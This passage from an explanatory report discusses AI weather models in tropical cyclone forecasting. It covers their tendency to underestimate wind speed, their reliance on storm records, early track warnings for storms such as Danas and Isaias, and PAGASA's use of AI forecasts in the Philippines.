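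NHC's shift also makes the intensity forecast depend on the estimate of the storm's current strength. If analysts working only from satellite images estimate a 100-kt storm at 90 kt, the shift will lower an otherwise correct forecast by about 10 kt, at least at short lead times.

WeatherNext Cyclones and the statistical corrections also need good storm records for training. If an agency reviewed its storms less carefully, or lost its reconnaissance aircraft, the models trained on its records would gradually get worse, and scores based on those records might not show it. AI is also starting to produce the intensity estimates themselves. China's satellite-based neural network had an average error of 3.9 m/s (about 8 kt) in a test on 2020 storms. Such estimates are useful, but if they dominate the records, future AI models will learn from the output of earlier ones and be scored against it.

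### AI maps without a forecaster

The public can now see many AI forecasts, including those from several models on the Hong Kong Observatory's Earth Weather site. A reader who doesn't know that AI models tend to underestimate wind speeds could wrongly conclude from a map like Pangu-Weather's for Saola that a storm will be weak. In September 2026, Lowry warned people to be wary for the rest of the season of weak hurricane forecasts from ECMWF's AI ensemble, because the correction was not yet in routine use.

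Weathernews (2025), a private forecasting company, explains that Japanese law requires typhoon track forecasts on television, in newspapers or on public websites to be based on the Japan Meteorological Agency's information. The company may give its own forecasts only to subscribers. The rule prevents conflicting messages in an emergency, but it would also keep a better private forecast from the public.

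### Speed and wider access

The clearest benefit of AI models for warnings so far is earlier notice of where a storm will go. In the Typhoon Committee's example, Severe Typhoon Danas turned sharply towards Taiwan in July 2025. Most AI models began to show the turn in their forecasts of 1 July, four days before Danas was named, while the physics-based models still predicted that it would cross the open Pacific. The physics-based forecasts moved closer to the actual track over the next two days.

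Warnings also depend on forecasts of when a storm will arrive. Lowry reports that, three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of Isaias's landfall to within a few hours, while the European and American physics-based ensembles predicted it at least a day too late. If NHC had used those ensembles to time a 36-hour warning, people would have had 12 hours of notice or less.

Because AI models run so quickly, Hogsett expects that forecasters may soon have thousands of possible outcomes for each storm. They could then state the chance that a storm will be a major hurricane at landfall, instead of relying on a single intensity forecast. But these probabilities will be unreliable if the ensemble is poorly calibrated, and adding members will not correct the error if all of them underestimate the winds.

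The speed of AI models also lets countries run global forecasts even if they could never afford to run a physics-based model at similar resolution. The Philippine weather service, PAGASA, now runs Pangu-Weather and GraphCast itself, starting from both the American and ECMWF analyses. It has also tried a model that the company Atmo tailored to the Philippines. Early versions of that model were slightly worse than ECMWF's physics-based model on track and very poor on intensity.

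AI forecasts can reach forecasters late even though the models need only minutes to produce them. Hong Kong runs a portal where Typhoon Committee members share AI forecasts, and PAGASA's forecasters checked it during the 2025 season. The forecasts appeared 6 to 18 hours after PAGASA had issued its first official forecast. The portal also covered storms only once they were named, at 34 kt. PAGASA starts issuing forecasts when a system is still a low-pressure area, because heavy rain from such systems can do harm in the Philippines well before the wind does. The committee plans to test the AI models on these weak systems in 2026, with Malaysia leading the work.
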